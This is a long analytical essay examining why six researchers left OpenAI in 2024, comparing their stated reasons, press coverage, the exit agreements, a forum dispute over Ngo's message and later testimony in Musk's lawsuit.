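News coverage can easily give the impression that the researchers' stated reasons agreed. Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year* placed Campbell's exit from OpenAI "amid concerns about its safety practices". In August, Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that he couldn't speak for all the colleagues who resigned before Campbell, but suspected they shared his belief that the company was "fairly close" to AGI and not ready "to handle all that entails".

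Brundage is the clearest counterexample, because he did not single OpenAI out as unready or judge whether it was on track. Adler's warning that nobody had solved alignment applied to every laboratory. Ngo later said that untrustworthy leadership was a significant factor in his leaving, but that bad safety policies were not. Campbell came closer to the claim, but she wrote only that OpenAI's approach to safety "might not be sufficient" for much more powerful systems.

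All six expressed some doubt that powerful AI would turn out well, although Krueger did so mainly by endorsing Leike's concerns. But Brundage thought OpenAI's own leaders would agree that the company wasn't ready, so a person could have this doubt and keep working there. The doubt therefore can't explain why these six left while others stayed.

### More good outside the company

Brundage and Campbell each wrote that they could do more good outside OpenAI. Ngo didn't quite say this, but he doubted the value of his work there and planned to continue it mostly on his own. Krueger, Kokotajlo and Adler didn't compare the good they could do inside and outside OpenAI in their original statements.

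The claim is therefore plausible for all six, but it is also true of many people who change jobs. A nurse who leaves a good hospital to work for a charity probably thinks she can do more good there, and her decision is little evidence of what the hospital is like.

The claim is evidence about OpenAI only if people who leave careless AI companies make it noticeably more often than people who leave careful ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of people who leave careless companies make the claim and 80% of people who leave careful ones do. A reader who thought there was a 20% chance that OpenAI was careless should then raise that to only about 22%.

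Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler all left without a new employer, which is slightly more telling. They probably didn't leave because of a rival's offer, so it is a little more likely that something at OpenAI made them want to leave. But well-paid researchers can afford a break, and Brundage planned to start a non-profit.

### How distrust and opportunity cost fit together

Kokotajlo's loss of confidence and Brundage's opportunity cost look quite different, but they can both affect the same decision.

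In an invented example, a researcher's work at OpenAI is worth 100 points if its leaders use it well and nothing if they ignore it. She thinks there is an 80% chance they will use it well, so she expects 80 points from staying. Her best outside option is worth 60, so she stays. If her trust falls to 50%, she expects only 50 points from staying, and she leaves. Her opportunity cost is still 60 points, because the outside option hasn't changed, but she now expects staying to be 10 points worse than leaving, when before she expected it to be 20 points better.

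Most of the other reasons and concerns can be included in the same calculation. Limits on publishing or the loss of a team reduce the 100 points her work could be worth. The credibility of being independent raises the value of the outside option. Competition can lower the 80%, because pressure from rivals may stop even well-meaning leaders at OpenAI from acting on her advice. Better accountability could raise that chance, since leaders who must explain their decisions have more reason to use good advice.

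Several small changes can also lead her to leave when no single one would. Suppose that her trust slips to 70%, the possible value of her work falls to 90 points, and the outside option improves to 65. Staying is now worth 63 points, so she leaves. If any one of these changes had not happened, she would have stayed. She could truthfully write, as Ngo did, that her decision had no single main driver, or decline to rank her reasons, as Brundage did.

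The stated reasons are therefore compatible, but reasons for leaving a job seldom contradict each other, so this doesn't show that the researchers agreed. For example, Brundage cited opportunity cost, which doesn't conflict with Kokotajlo's distrust but is no evidence that Brundage shared it.

### Where the six disagree

The researchers disagreed more about whether other people should work at OpenAI. Brundage recommended it in many or most cases, not only for safety jobs. He thought people who worked on products or more capable models could do a lot of good if they also used their influence to make the company safer.

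Kokotajlo gave no career advice in his April statements, but his reason for leaving makes Brundage's advice hard to accept. If OpenAI is going to behave irresponsibly around the time of AGI, an engineer who helps it reach AGI sooner makes things worse, unless she can also change how it behaves. Kokotajlo said little changed after he urged Sam Altman to pivot to safety.

The main question is how much employees can change the company. Brundage thought that what everyone there said and did shaped its culture, and that the effects could last until it had much more powerful systems. He also had successes, such as the red teaming programme his teams had started. But he built that record at a much smaller company, and he ended as an adviser to the board. A new engineer in late 2024 would have been one of about 1,700 employees, so his advice was probably too optimistic for most people in ordinary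 product jobs.

Kokotajlo and Adler also point to different remedies. Better leaders could fix the problem if it is mainly how OpenAI's leaders behave, but if it is the race, they would face the same pressure, and only rules that bind every company would help much. Both men could be partly right, since competition plausibly explains a hurried launch but is a poor explanation for threatening to take departing employees' vested equity.

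### How independent the six were

Six critics are much more persuasive than one only if each adds something new, and these six had much in common. Krueger, Ngo, Campbell and Adler had all worked under Brundage, and Kokotajlo belonged to the governance team, largely the same group. They went through the same board crisis and watched many of the same colleagues leave. Fortune reported that, by Kokotajlo's count, the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to 16 by August 2024. Campbell named Brundage's exit in explaining her own, and Adler had commented on a draft of Brundage's essay before he left.

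Kokotajlo told Fortune that the exits were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up". He was probably right, but people who left separately could still have relied on the same information, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. Another insider, quoted in The Decoder, described trust at OpenAI "collapsing bit by bit, like dominoes falling one by one". If one person's loss of trust helped to cause the next person's, counting them separately also exaggerates the evidence.

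Krueger and Brundage may also have formed some of their opinions together. Krueger warned in May that companies could divide their critics. In October Brundage wrote that it was very sad to see people in the field become polarised over which risks mattered most, and that "we don't have to choose one thing to care about". He had been her manager, and they could easily have reached that view in conversation rather than independently.

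A hypothetical calculation shows how much it matters whether the statements are independent. Suppose a reader starts with odds of 1 to 4, or a 20% probability, that OpenAI was neglecting its responsibilities. Suppose also that each statement is twice as likely if this claim is true as if it is false, so each independent statement doubles the odds.

| Independent statements | Odds that the claim is true | Probability |
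|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 1 to 2 | 33% |
| 2 | Even | 50% |
| 3 | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| 4 | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| 6 | 16 to 1 | 94% |

If all six statements are independent, the reader should be nearly certain. If they amount to only two independent statements, the odds are even.

The six statements are not independent evidence that OpenAI was neglecting its responsibilities, because reading one helps to predict the others even when the reader already knows whether that claim is true. For example, anyone who read in October that OpenAI was breaking up the AGI Readiness team could have guessed that some of its members would soon leave, whether or not the claim was true.

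It seems fair to count these as about three independent statements. Kokotajlo left first. Krueger decided to leave before she heard about Sutskever and Leike, and her complaints were different from his. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler left within about five weeks of each other, after the same reorganisation and the same difficult year, so their statements together are closer to one statement than to four. Three statements give odds of 2 to 1, but the starting odds and the doubling are invented, so this is not an estimate of how OpenAI behaved.

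Some of the statements are also stronger evidence than others. Brundage could have given his reasons for leaving a company that had behaved well, so they are very weak evidence that OpenAI behaved badly. Agreement on a specific fact is stronger evidence, especially between people with different attitudes to the company. Brundage wrote that the limits on publishing had become too much for him. Two months earlier, Kokotajlo had described a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI. He told Fortune that OpenAI's communications and lobbying staff had a growing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Kokotajlo was a harsh critic of OpenAI by then and Brundage was still friendly to it, so shared hostility is unlikely to explain both complaints. Their agreement is decent evidence that the limits were a real burden.

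The six are also not a random sample of the people who left. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post written soon after Kelsey Piper's stories about the exit agreements, estimated that more than 500 former staff might have signed them. Few of those people have publicly explained why they left. Someone who leaves contented has little reason to write about it, so complaints are probably overrepresented in public statements. Until May 2024 the agreements had the opposite effect, because they silenced people who had complaints. The calculation also leaves out colleagues who saw the same events and stayed, some of whom may have thought OpenAI was behaving well enough.

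### Tone before and after the exit agreements

OpenAI withdrew its ban on criticism in late May 2024, after Kokotajlo's April statements and a day after Krueger's thread. The four who wrote later were mostly warmer towards the company, though they should have been harsher if the ban had been making people's statements milder. All four wrote fondly of working there. Adler's thread was bleak, but his fear was about the whole industry.

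However, this comparison can't measure what the ban did, because neither of the two earlier writers was under it. Kokotajlo had refused to sign the agreement. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* lists Krueger among those not subject to it, either because she didn't sign it or because OpenAI never offered it. Assuming the later four left on the new standard terms, all six were free to criticise the company when they wrote.

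The ban could still have affected who spoke. A mildly critical employee who left in early 2024 would probably have signed the agreement to keep their equity and then said nothing, while someone with the same views who left that November could publish them. So the average public statement could have become milder after the ban ended, even if nobody's opinion of OpenAI had improved.

Kokotajlo was harsher in June than in April, but the end of a ban he had never accepted can't explain that.

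The difference in tone has many other possible explanations. Ngo and Campbell were writing to colleagues they liked, and people tend to be kinder in such messages than in one line on a profile page. Beth Barnes, commenting on the post about the agreements, said that researchers also hold back criticism because they want to be neutral experts rather than an advocacy group. That could well have mattered to Brundage, who was about to start work as an independent policy expert.

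The date of the withdrawal doesn't reliably show when people felt free to speak, either. Another commenter had received an email from OpenAI releasing him from the ban, but thought he was still forbidden to mention that it had existed. He said nothing publicly until the company gave him permission.

With only six cases, even a perfect pattern would be weak evidence. If the two earliest statements had also been the two harshest, the probability of that happening by chance would have been 1 in 15. The departure dates also weren't random. The later four left after a summer of public criticism of OpenAI and the break-up of their own team, and either could have affected their tone as much as the end of the ban did.

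## What the statements left out and how observers read them

When Daniel Kokotajlo explained his resignation in April 2024, he didn't mention the board crisis, in which three directors focused on AGI safety lost their seats. In August he told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that he had begun to consider leaving before the crisis and should have just done so. He said of the crisis, "That sort of sealed the deal." He may have meant his own decision or the direction of the company, but either way the crisis clearly mattered to him.

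The other five left gaps too, and journalists, bloggers and forum users filled them in very differently.

### The missing details

The table shows which checkable details each person gave in their original statement. "Later" marks details that Kokotajlo added between June and August 2024.

| Person | Specific decision or incident behind the exit | Named person criticised | Objection raised inside OpenAI | What would have made them stay |
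|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Later | Later | Later | Later, in part |
| Krueger | No | No | No | No |
| Brundage | No | No | In general terms | No |
| Ngo | No | No | No | No |
| Campbell | Yes | No | No | Implied |
| Adler | No | No | No | No |

Only Rosie Campbell tied her exit to a particular decision, the break-up of the AGI Readiness team. Richard Ngo came next closest, but he cited "the events of the last twelve months" rather than a specific incident.

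None of the six criticised anyone by name when they left. Kokotajlo did so later, telling Goldman that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman seemed to have been "consolidating power" since the board crisis, though he admitted he had no access to what went on behind the scenes.

Knowing what the researchers had objected to internally would be especially useful, because readers can learn more about OpenAI's leaders from a complaint they heard and rejected than from one nobody raised. Miles Brundage wrote that he had told executives and the board what the company needed to do, but did not say how they responded. Kokotajlo is the only one of the six who publicly reported both a request and a response, in his June account of a conversation with Altman.

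Jan Leike had said more than this without giving away any secrets. He wrote on 17 May that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leadership about its core priorities, "until we finally reached a breaking point", as quoted in *Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resign from OpenAI*.

The six also said little about what would have kept them at OpenAI. Campbell implied that a place to continue her research might have been enough, and Kokotajlo later said he had hoped for much more investment in safety research. Gretchen Krueger listed seven things to improve but didn't say that improving them would have made her stay. The lack of stated conditions makes the company harder to judge. If Ngo had written that he would stay once the board explained why it dismissed Altman, for example, readers could have asked whether that demand was reasonable and whether OpenAI had refused it.

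### Two colleagues who gave no reason

Cullen O'Keefe and Girish Sastry also worked on policy at OpenAI and left, and neither appears to have publicly explained why in any detail.

O'Keefe, who left in the same month as Kokotajlo, had worked in policy and legal roles, according to Lawfare. He went to the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), where he is now managing director of research and leads the Legal Frontiers team. LawAI's biography of him mentions OpenAI only as a previous employer. It also lists his recent publications, including a November 2026 commentary on how AI that nobody can monitor undermines accountability.

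The ban on criticism can't explain O'Keefe's silence, because he said in 2024 that he had no non-disparagement obligation to OpenAI. In the two and a half years since, he has published steadily on how to govern AI, but he does not seem to have given a grievance as his reason for leaving. The simplest explanation is that O'Keefe, a lawyer, found a job that suited him better, though he may have had complaints he preferred to keep to himself.

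Observers disagreed on whether to count him among the departing safety staff. Gizmodo did, while Mowshowitz kept him off his list.

Even less is known about Sastry. He worked on forecasting, compute governance and security policy in the Policy Research team and is now an independent researcher, according to *Girish Sastry*, a short biography from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. His working independently now doesn't show that he left for the same reasons as Brundage, who wanted to be independent. People become independent researchers for many reasons, including not having decided what to do next.

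Leaving both men out could distort the comparison of the six. The comparison would overstate how unhappy OpenAI's policy staff were if the two men left contentedly, and understate it if they left unhappily. There isn't enough evidence to tell how they left.

### The people who stayed

Most of OpenAI's employees did not resign, and they have said very little publicly about these departures. Casey Newton of the newsletter Platformer thought in June 2024 that most seemed content under the new board, and noted that jobs at the company were still highly sought after.

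Kokotajlo, one of OpenAI's harshest critics, had friends who were still working on AGI safety there. He told Goldman that some members of the former Superalignment team had moved to other teams, where the company let them work on similar projects. This counts in OpenAI's favour. It also shows that research can continue after its team is disbanded, although Campbell found nowhere at OpenAI to continue hers.

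In a later interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, Ngo recalled that staff disagreed about the exit agreements when they became public. Some said that such terms were fairly normal for a hedge fund. Others replied that OpenAI wasn't trying to be a hedge fund and should hold itself to very high standards. So colleagues who knew the same facts disagreed about how bad they were, and some of those who stayed probably did so because they thought the company's conduct was ordinary.

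Kokotajlo gave a less flattering explanation. He argued that the majority and people's incentives shape what counts as a reasonable view inside a company, so it was "not surprising" that AI companies concluded that it would be good for humanity if they won the race. This is a fair reason not to treat contentment as proof that all was well. But the argument also applies to those who left, because a researcher who moves from OpenAI to a circle of AI safety non-profits joins another group with a majority view and its own incentives.

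Beth Barnes, the former OpenAI employee who founded METR, liked the idea of letting current employees add anonymous caveats or contradictions to certain public statements chosen by their company, such as a promise to pause development if a model reached a dangerous level. The company would have to display these comments next to the statement. If OpenAI had done this with its promise of computing power to the Superalignment team, the public might have learned of the shortfall from current staff instead of from leaks.

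### Why they might have said so little

Legal limits, loyalty, influence, career interest and having nothing specific to report could each explain some of what the statements left out, though they don't all explain the same omissions.

Confidentiality best explains why the statements lack internal detail. In a comment under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Barnes listed it first among the pressures that discourage criticism.

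If legal restrictions were the main thing keeping people quiet, they should say more when those restrictions loosen. William Saunders, a member of the Superalignment team, did. He resigned in February 2024 and announced it on a forum without giving a reason. When a reader asked him to elaborate, he replied, "No comment." OpenAI withdrew its ban on criticism in May. Saunders signed the Right to Warn letter in June, and in August he and Kokotajlo wrote that they had resigned from OpenAI because they "lost trust that it would safely, honestly, and responsibly develop its AI systems", as quoted in The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher believes company is "fairly close" to AGI*. He had this complaint when he resigned, or at least later described his exit that way.

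But the law doesn't explain why people didn't mention events that newspapers had already reported. By November 2024 these included the board crisis, the exit agreements and the plan to become a for-profit company. Ngo could have said which of these troubled him without revealing anything confidential.

Loyalty to colleagues is more likely to explain the missing names. Krueger thanked her teammates, and Ngo and Campbell were writing to people they had worked with for years. Writing "my director ignored the test results" would have exposed one recognisable person to public anger. Loyalty would look like the main cause if leavers criticised executives they barely knew but spared the people they had worked beside, or if they became more specific after their friends had also left. Kokotajlo partly fits this pattern, because he eventually criticised only two people by name, the chief executive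 and the president.

A person may also keep quiet to stay influential, as Garrison Lovely, who writes Obsolete, suggested about Brundage. He reasoned that a safety researcher who leaves and attacks the company puts pressure on it and may make regulation more likely, but also discourages other cautious people from working there. That hardly matters if the company's leaders will never change, since those people would have achieved nothing, but if the leaders can still be persuaded, scaring off everyone who might persuade them could do serious damage, especially if AGI is only a few years off and few laws apply to it.

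Lovely called this a hypothesis and thought it completely possible that Brundage had few complaints. Some evidence for the hypothesis is that Brundage stressed how much an AI company's culture depends on its staff and advised people to join. Better evidence would be a private memo far blunter than the essay, or a change of tone once the executives had stopped listening. Less than five months after leaving, Brundage publicly criticised OpenAI's account of its own history. That fits Lovely's hypothesis, but it fits equally well if OpenAI did something new that annoyed him.

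Career interest is harder to assess because it can lead people either to understate their concerns or to exaggerate them. Someone who hopes to test OpenAI's models or advise a government has a reason to be polite. Another commenter under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* argued that a senior job in AI policy or safety testing usually discourages people from attacking AI companies anyway, because they don't want to look partisan. But under another forum post, a reader pointed out that "quitting for safety reasons" sounds better than quitting over poor performance, so a leaver might exaggerate a safety concern. There is no sign that any of the six did this.

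If career concerns kept people quiet, leavers whose next job depended on access to OpenAI should have made consistently milder statements than those whose next job did not. Six people are too few to test this, and four of them had no next employer when they left.

Finally, there may have been no incident to report. People often lose trust through many small disappointments, none of which would persuade an outsider. Examples might include a manager cancelling a review, a safety team getting fewer chips than it requested, or a launch being moved up by a week. Kokotajlo described his loss of trust as gradual, and Ngo wrote that his decision had no single main driver. Some forum users wondered whether Saunders and others had left over ordinary office politics, though Saunders's later letter makes that unlikely in his case.

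Gradual disappointment, together with confidentiality, seems the most plausible explanation for why the autumn statements don't describe specific incidents. Loyalty and the wish to keep some influence probably account for more of the gentle tone. The case for gradual disappointment would be stronger if people who later spoke freely, or under oath, still described a slow drift, and weaker if they revealed particular events they had known about when they left.

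### Newton and the thin allegations

Newton complained about the lack of detail on the day the Right to Warn letter came out. He wrote that readers looking for jaw-dropping allegations would be disappointed, because Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times was about the Bing test, and Microsoft denied it. He accepted that confidentiality agreements might explain why the charges felt "so thin".

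Newton also complained that the signers did not connect their general worries to their companies' products and decisions, and had little to say about what safe development would look like in practice. Confidentiality agreements don't explain this, because a former employee could still propose, for example, that a company test every major model for three months and let outsiders publish the results. Newton preferred a 165-page paper published that same day by Leopold Aschenbrenner, the Superalignment researcher OpenAI had fired. He found its hypotheses untestable for now, but thought it gave a more complete view of the problem.

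He was right about this omission but a little hard on the letter. Its signers were asking for permission to give details, so it is odd to fault them for leaving those details out. They also made four concrete requests, about the treatment of employees rather than the testing of models.

Newton predicted that the letter would be a "Rorschach test" that people who already feared AI would welcome as evidence that insiders took the danger seriously, while sceptics would see one more warning without evidence. He sympathised with the signers, since journalists also warn about problems that haven't happened yet, but he thought the AI safety argument had begun to feel "a bit tedious" while the harms of chatbots were mostly funny.

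He thought the letter fit a cycle he had seen at Meta, Google and Twitter. In this cycle, a company hires idealistic people to build safeguards and prioritizes their work for a while. Executives then lose interest and cut the team's funding. Some members speak out, and the company breaks up the team and announces that safety is now everyone's responsibility. The end of AGI Readiness four months later resembles the last step, since OpenAI spread its members across other teams. But Brundage hadn't denounced the company, and there is no public evidence that his team's funding had fallen.

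OpenAI's reply to the signers did not address the criticism that their letter lacked details. The company had no reason to address it, because the criticism helped OpenAI.

### One exodus or several?

Many reporters treated the 2024 departures as a single story. On 15 May Fortune grouped Kokotajlo with Ilya Sutskever, Leike, Aschenbrenner and Saunders, who all worked on the technical side, and asked whether the safety team was being hollowed out. It also reproduced a post by the Dutch historian Rutger Bregman about an "exodus of safety researchers". OpenAI did not respond to Fortune's request for comment. In October Business Insider called Brundage the latest "safety researcher" to leave and mentioned him alongside three departing executives, Mira Murati, Bob McGrew and Barret Zoph.

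Grouping the departures together was a reasonable way to show how many senior people OpenAI was losing, but it became misleading when reporters gave the whole group the same motive. PC Gamer's strongest evidence for its claim about a lack of investment in safety was Leike's complaint about "shiny products". Neither of the two policy researchers it discussed, Brundage and Campbell, had made that complaint.

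TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* similarly reported that Brundage had cited concerns with OpenAI's internal policies on AGI safety, and called Campbell's announcement "much vaguer". But Brundage mentioned gaps when addressing whether any leading laboratory was ready, not when listing his reasons for leaving. Campbell was vague about the "shifts" that unsettled her, but she was more specific than Brundage about which event at OpenAI had made her leave.

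Fortune found a narrower pattern in October, noting that Brundage wasn't the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research. Altman had earlier criticised Helen Toner for co-writing a paper that implicitly criticised the company. This comparison is better than most because both cases involve publication. But Toner was a board member whose paper angered Altman after it appeared, while Brundage was an employee whose papers went through a review he had helped to design. Both cases show that OpenAI cared about what people connected with it published, but only Toner's shows Altman personally objecting to criticism. When the issue later came up among its economists, OpenAI denied suppressing research, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

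### Kokotajlo's count

The most widely repeated number was Kokotajlo's August 2024 estimate that OpenAI's AGI safety staff had fallen from about 30 to 16. That is a drop of about 47%, or "nearly half" in Goldman's headline. Lovely later cited the same report in writing that "more than half" had left, but Kokotajlo's figures don't support that.

The count is one former employee's estimate, made four months after he left, and no one has published a list of the 30 to check it against. It covers only people working on the risks of future AGI. Others at OpenAI worked on the safety of current models, as Goldman noted. The count also tracks only existing staff, so it doesn't show how many new safety researchers OpenAI had hired.

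The people Goldman named as having left were technical researchers, including the co-founder John Schulman, so Kokotajlo's number is poor evidence about the governance staff. Brundage, Ngo, Campbell and Adler were also all still at OpenAI when he gave it.

Some of the 30 would have left in any case, and Lovely offered a rough way to estimate how many. He looked at four papers that Brundage co-wrote in 2019 and 2020 and found that only five of the 29 authors then at OpenAI were still there in October 2024. Over about five years, that means roughly 30% of those remaining left each year. At the same rate, six or seven of the 30 would have left between January and late August 2024, about half as many as Kokotajlo counted.

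This suggests that the losses of 2024 were unusually high, even for a company with heavy turnover. But the comparison is crude. Several of the 29 authors left to found Anthropic, so the 30% includes an earlier split. If turnover elsewhere in the company was lower, the loss of 14 people stands out more. The break-up of one technical team could account for many of the 14, though, and those departures would then reflect one decision rather than separate judgements.

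Kokotajlo said only that he suspected his colleagues shared his view of OpenAI. The Decoder's opening turned this into a statement that the departures "likely stem from disagreements" about managing the risks. The article reported further down that he hadn't commented on specific reasons for all of them, so someone who read only the opening could mistake his suspicion for a finding.

He was less guarded about OpenAI's policy, calling its opposition to SB 1047 in some sense "a betrayal of the plan that we had as of 2022". Under that plan, as he described it, OpenAI and other companies would evaluate the long-term risks of AGI and voluntarily commit to what they would do when a model crossed a dangerous threshold. Legislators could then use the results as a template for law. He and Saunders wrote that OpenAI's objections to the bill did "not seem in good faith". This is one of the few places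 where any of the six described a concrete expectation that he thought the company had abandoned.

OpenAI's reply to Goldman repeated its statement from June almost word for word. The company did not dispute the figure of 16 or offer another, although only OpenAI could have given an exact number. In the same month as the reply, it appointed Zico Kolter, a professor who studies AI security, to its board.

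Several well-known researchers would have drawn a different conclusion from the same figures. Goldman cited Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun among those who thought the fear of AGI was overhyped and the technology decades away. On that view, moving staff from AGI safety to current products would be sensible. A timeline of decades looks much less plausible at the end of 2026, but it was a respectable position when OpenAI was making these choices.

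### Lovely and the end of an era

Lovely saw Brundage's exit as "yet another sign that OpenAI, as we knew it, is dead". He took the title of his piece from Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who had worked with Brundage and responded to the news with "end of an era".

His case rested on who had left and on what OpenAI was becoming. He recalled the staff's slogan during the board crisis, "OpenAI is nothing without its people", and observed that a year later the people were mostly different. He was right. The company had grown from about 770 employees to 1,700, so at least 55% had joined since the crisis even if nobody had left. But that figure measures hiring, and a company can replace its culture by growing quickly, without anyone resigning in protest.

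Lovely also pointed out that OpenAI had removed Aleksander Madry from a senior safety role in July and given his safety duties to another team. He quoted Jeffrey Wu, a technical researcher who left that month and told Vox in September that the original non-profit seemed to have been "disempowered" and its mission reinterpreted to suit profit. Wu's remark supports Lovely's reading much more directly than anything Brundage wrote.

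Lovely found it "hard not to think" that Brundage's timing was related to the planned for-profit company. His one good piece of evidence was Brundage's 2019 remark that OpenAI's non-profit status had helped attract him. But Brundage published thousands of words about his decision without giving the restructuring as a reason. The press had already reported the plan, so confidentiality would not have stopped him from mentioning it. He may have kept quiet about it out of tact, but the link remains Lovely's inference.

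"End of an era" describes the company well. By the end of 2024, the head of policy research, both leaders of Superalignment and most of the people who wrote OpenAI's early policy papers had left. The phrase explains Brundage's own departure much less well, because he could have wanted independence from the old OpenAI too. One of Lovely's readers thought that the old OpenAI had only ever been a dream shared by employees, investors and the public, and that its end could be explained without assuming bad intentions.

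OpenAI, which had publicly supported Brundage's decision, said nothing to suggest that his departure marked a change in the company.

### A dispute about Ngo's message

Forum users argued about these statements in late January 2025, and one of the people they were discussing seems to have replied. The argument began in the comments on Buck Shlegeris's post *Ten people on the inside*, published the day after Steven Adler's thread. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI safely even if it has bad goals. He imagined a careless, hurried AI company where only ten employees seriously worried about losing control of its AI, and asked what those ten should do. He thought they could gather evidence of the danger and introduce safety measures that burdened the company so little that nobody would bother to stop them.

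A reader asked whether this meant that fewer safety staff should quit in protest. A reply that appears to be by Shlegeris questioned the premise. He said he had talked to many people who had left leading AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough, and most had not criticised the company directly afterwards. In his experience, they mainly left because they found working there very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere. None of the six gave unpleasantness as a reason, and most said they had enjoyed the job. They may have been happier than the people he knew, or thought it impolite to say otherwise.

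Another commenter, whom others in the thread call Zac, thought that only one or two safety researchers had ever left a leading company to protest poor safety policies. A second commenter disagreed and estimated that about six people had called OpenAI's attitude reckless when they announced their exits, naming Kokotajlo, Saunders, Ngo, Adler and Brundage. The second commenter conceded that it was hard to say they had quit to protest, but said they had "definitely used their leaving to protest".

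Zac replied that neither Brundage nor Ngo had cited safety policies as a reason for resigning. His opponent agreed about Brundage's statement but thought Brundage's harsher blog posts since then had made the connection clear. He had "a very different read" on Ngo. He admitted that some of this was "tea-leaf reading".

Ngo almost certainly wrote the next reply, which mentions "me leaving" in answer to a disagreement over "Richard's message". He wrote that the untrustworthiness of OpenAI's leadership was a significant factor in his decision and that bad safety policies were not, two things the others had conflated. He did wish that OpenAI would adopt a few particular policies, above all better security. But if that had been why he left, he wrote, he would first have tried harder to find out what security OpenAI already had and would have made specific objections internally.

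He also said he was reluctant to judge the company by its policies because it was very hard to know which ones a laboratory should have, and because many that safety advocates had pushed for, including some of his own, were mostly for show. In his view, they were useful because a company that accepted an expensive rule showed it was serious, even if the rule prevented little harm.

Ngo suspected that the disagreement was partly about what "safety policy" meant. He thought someone could reasonably use the term for a policy of not making employees sign non-disparagement agreements, but he would call that corporate governance. Another participant then confirmed that he had meant the term in the broader sense and said that he and Zac had probably misunderstood each other.

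Zac was right about both men on the narrow meaning. His opponent was right that Ngo's polite sentence about "unanswered questions" contained a serious criticism of the people in charge. A reader in November 2024 could have seen the distrust in that sentence, but could not have known that Ngo doubted the leaders' trustworthiness rather than their safety policies.

Ngo's reply also offers a less suspicious explanation for why some of the statements mention no internal objections. An employee worried about weak security can ask for specific improvements, but one who doubts the chief executive's honesty has no such clear request to make and may see little point in asking the executive to fix the problem.

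Ngo did not say in that exchange what had made the leaders untrustworthy. In his interview with Hsu, he said that Altman had "a very earnest mode" and "a Machiavellian mode", and that people were shocked when Altman switched between them because he was so good at both. Ngo had known Altman fairly well. Altman had recruited him with a message on Facebook, and the two met regularly while Ngo was at OpenAI. Yet Ngo insisted that he was not alluding to anything private and that anyone could see the two modes in OpenAI's public dramas. If so, he may have left less out of his resignation message than readers suspected, and the events behind his distrust were largely public.

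## Later testimony and disclosures that test the 2024 reasons

In April 2025, five of the six researchers took a public position on who should control OpenAI, an issue none of them had given as a reason for leaving. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs the rival developer xAI, was suing the company and Sam Altman for betraying its non-profit mission. Kokotajlo, Krueger, Ngo, Campbell and Adler were among twelve former employees who asked the judge to hear their views. Girish Sastry joined them, but Brundage, the sixth researcher, did not. *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit* (Goldman, 2025) lists all twelve names.

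### The brief on non-profit control

The twelve offered the court an amicus brief, which gives a judge information or arguments from people outside the lawsuit. Lawrence Lessig, who had represented Kokotajlo's group the year before, filed it on 11 April. They argued that a restructuring that removed the non-profit's controlling role "would fundamentally violate its mission", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Ex-OpenAI Staff Oppose Startup Overhaul in Musk Legal Fight* (2025).

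Control matters if, for example, OpenAI's testers want six more months with a model that would earn $2 billion in that time. If a non-profit controls the business, its directors can order the delay because their duty is to the mission. If it only owns shares, it can spend its dividends on good causes but can't stop the launch.

OpenAI replied that its non-profit "isn't going anywhere" and that its business would become a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit. That left open whether the non-profit would control the business, since it could continue to exist without doing so. In May 2025 the company announced that the non-profit would keep control after all.

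Adler, Kokotajlo, Krueger and Sastry had also signed an open letter in late April, *Not for Private Gain* (2025), asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. According to *Ex-OpenAI employees sign open letter to California AG* (Goldman, 2025), the signers warned that the plan would strip those officials of their power to protect the public. They also wrote in the letter that OpenAI was trying to build AGI, "but building AGI is not its mission". Campbell had told her colleagues nearly the same thing in 2024, though neither she nor Ngo signed the letter.

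Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers declined to accept the employees' brief, explaining in a footnote that it contained "factual assertions" and did not help her with the legal issues she had to decide. OpenAI was then asking her to dismiss parts of the case. A judge deciding such a motion mostly asks whether the claims could succeed if the allegations were true. New evidence from former employees was therefore of little use to her, and her refusal doesn't mean she thought they were wrong.

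Kokotajlo and Krueger left OpenAI months before the restructuring plan became widely known, so they could hardly have complained about it in their first statements. Ngo, Campbell and Adler left late enough to complain about it but didn't. Ngo's "unanswered questions" may have included the plan, and Krueger's demand for accountability could cover a board's power over a business, but both readings are partly guesswork.

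The Right to Warn letter is compatible with the brief, even though its signers doubted that "bespoke structures of corporate governance" would be enough to keep AI companies in check. People can consider a safeguard insufficient and still object to its removal. In his June 2024 thread, which Mowshowitz reproduced, Kokotajlo had already complained that the public relied on AI companies to govern themselves while "profit motives" pushed them to hurry.

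The brief is therefore good evidence of what the five thought in 2025 but poor evidence of why they left. The same is true of Sastry. Reuters' *OpenAI restructure* (2025) fairly described the group as backing Musk's lawsuit, but agreeing with Musk about non-profit control doesn't imply agreeing with him about much else. Brundage may have disagreed with the brief, or wanted to stay out of a fight between two AI companies while he built a reputation for independence.

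### Campbell's testimony

The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and Musk's lawyers called Campbell as a witness on 7 May. She testified that OpenAI was "very research-focused" when she joined and that people there often talked about AGI and safety, but that over time it became "more like a product-focused organization", according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*. She had also worried that the directors who joined after Altman's return in 2023 lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those they replaced, the Piedmont Exedra reported.

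The table compares her message of November 2024 with the testimony that reporters recorded.

| Message to colleagues, 2024 | Testimony, 2026 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| She was leaving after Brundage's exit and "the dissolution of the AGI Readiness team" | OpenAI dissolved the team, and about half its members left the company | Same reason, with a new detail |
| She couldn't see a place to continue "this kind of work internally" | She saw no openings for the work she wanted to do | Same |
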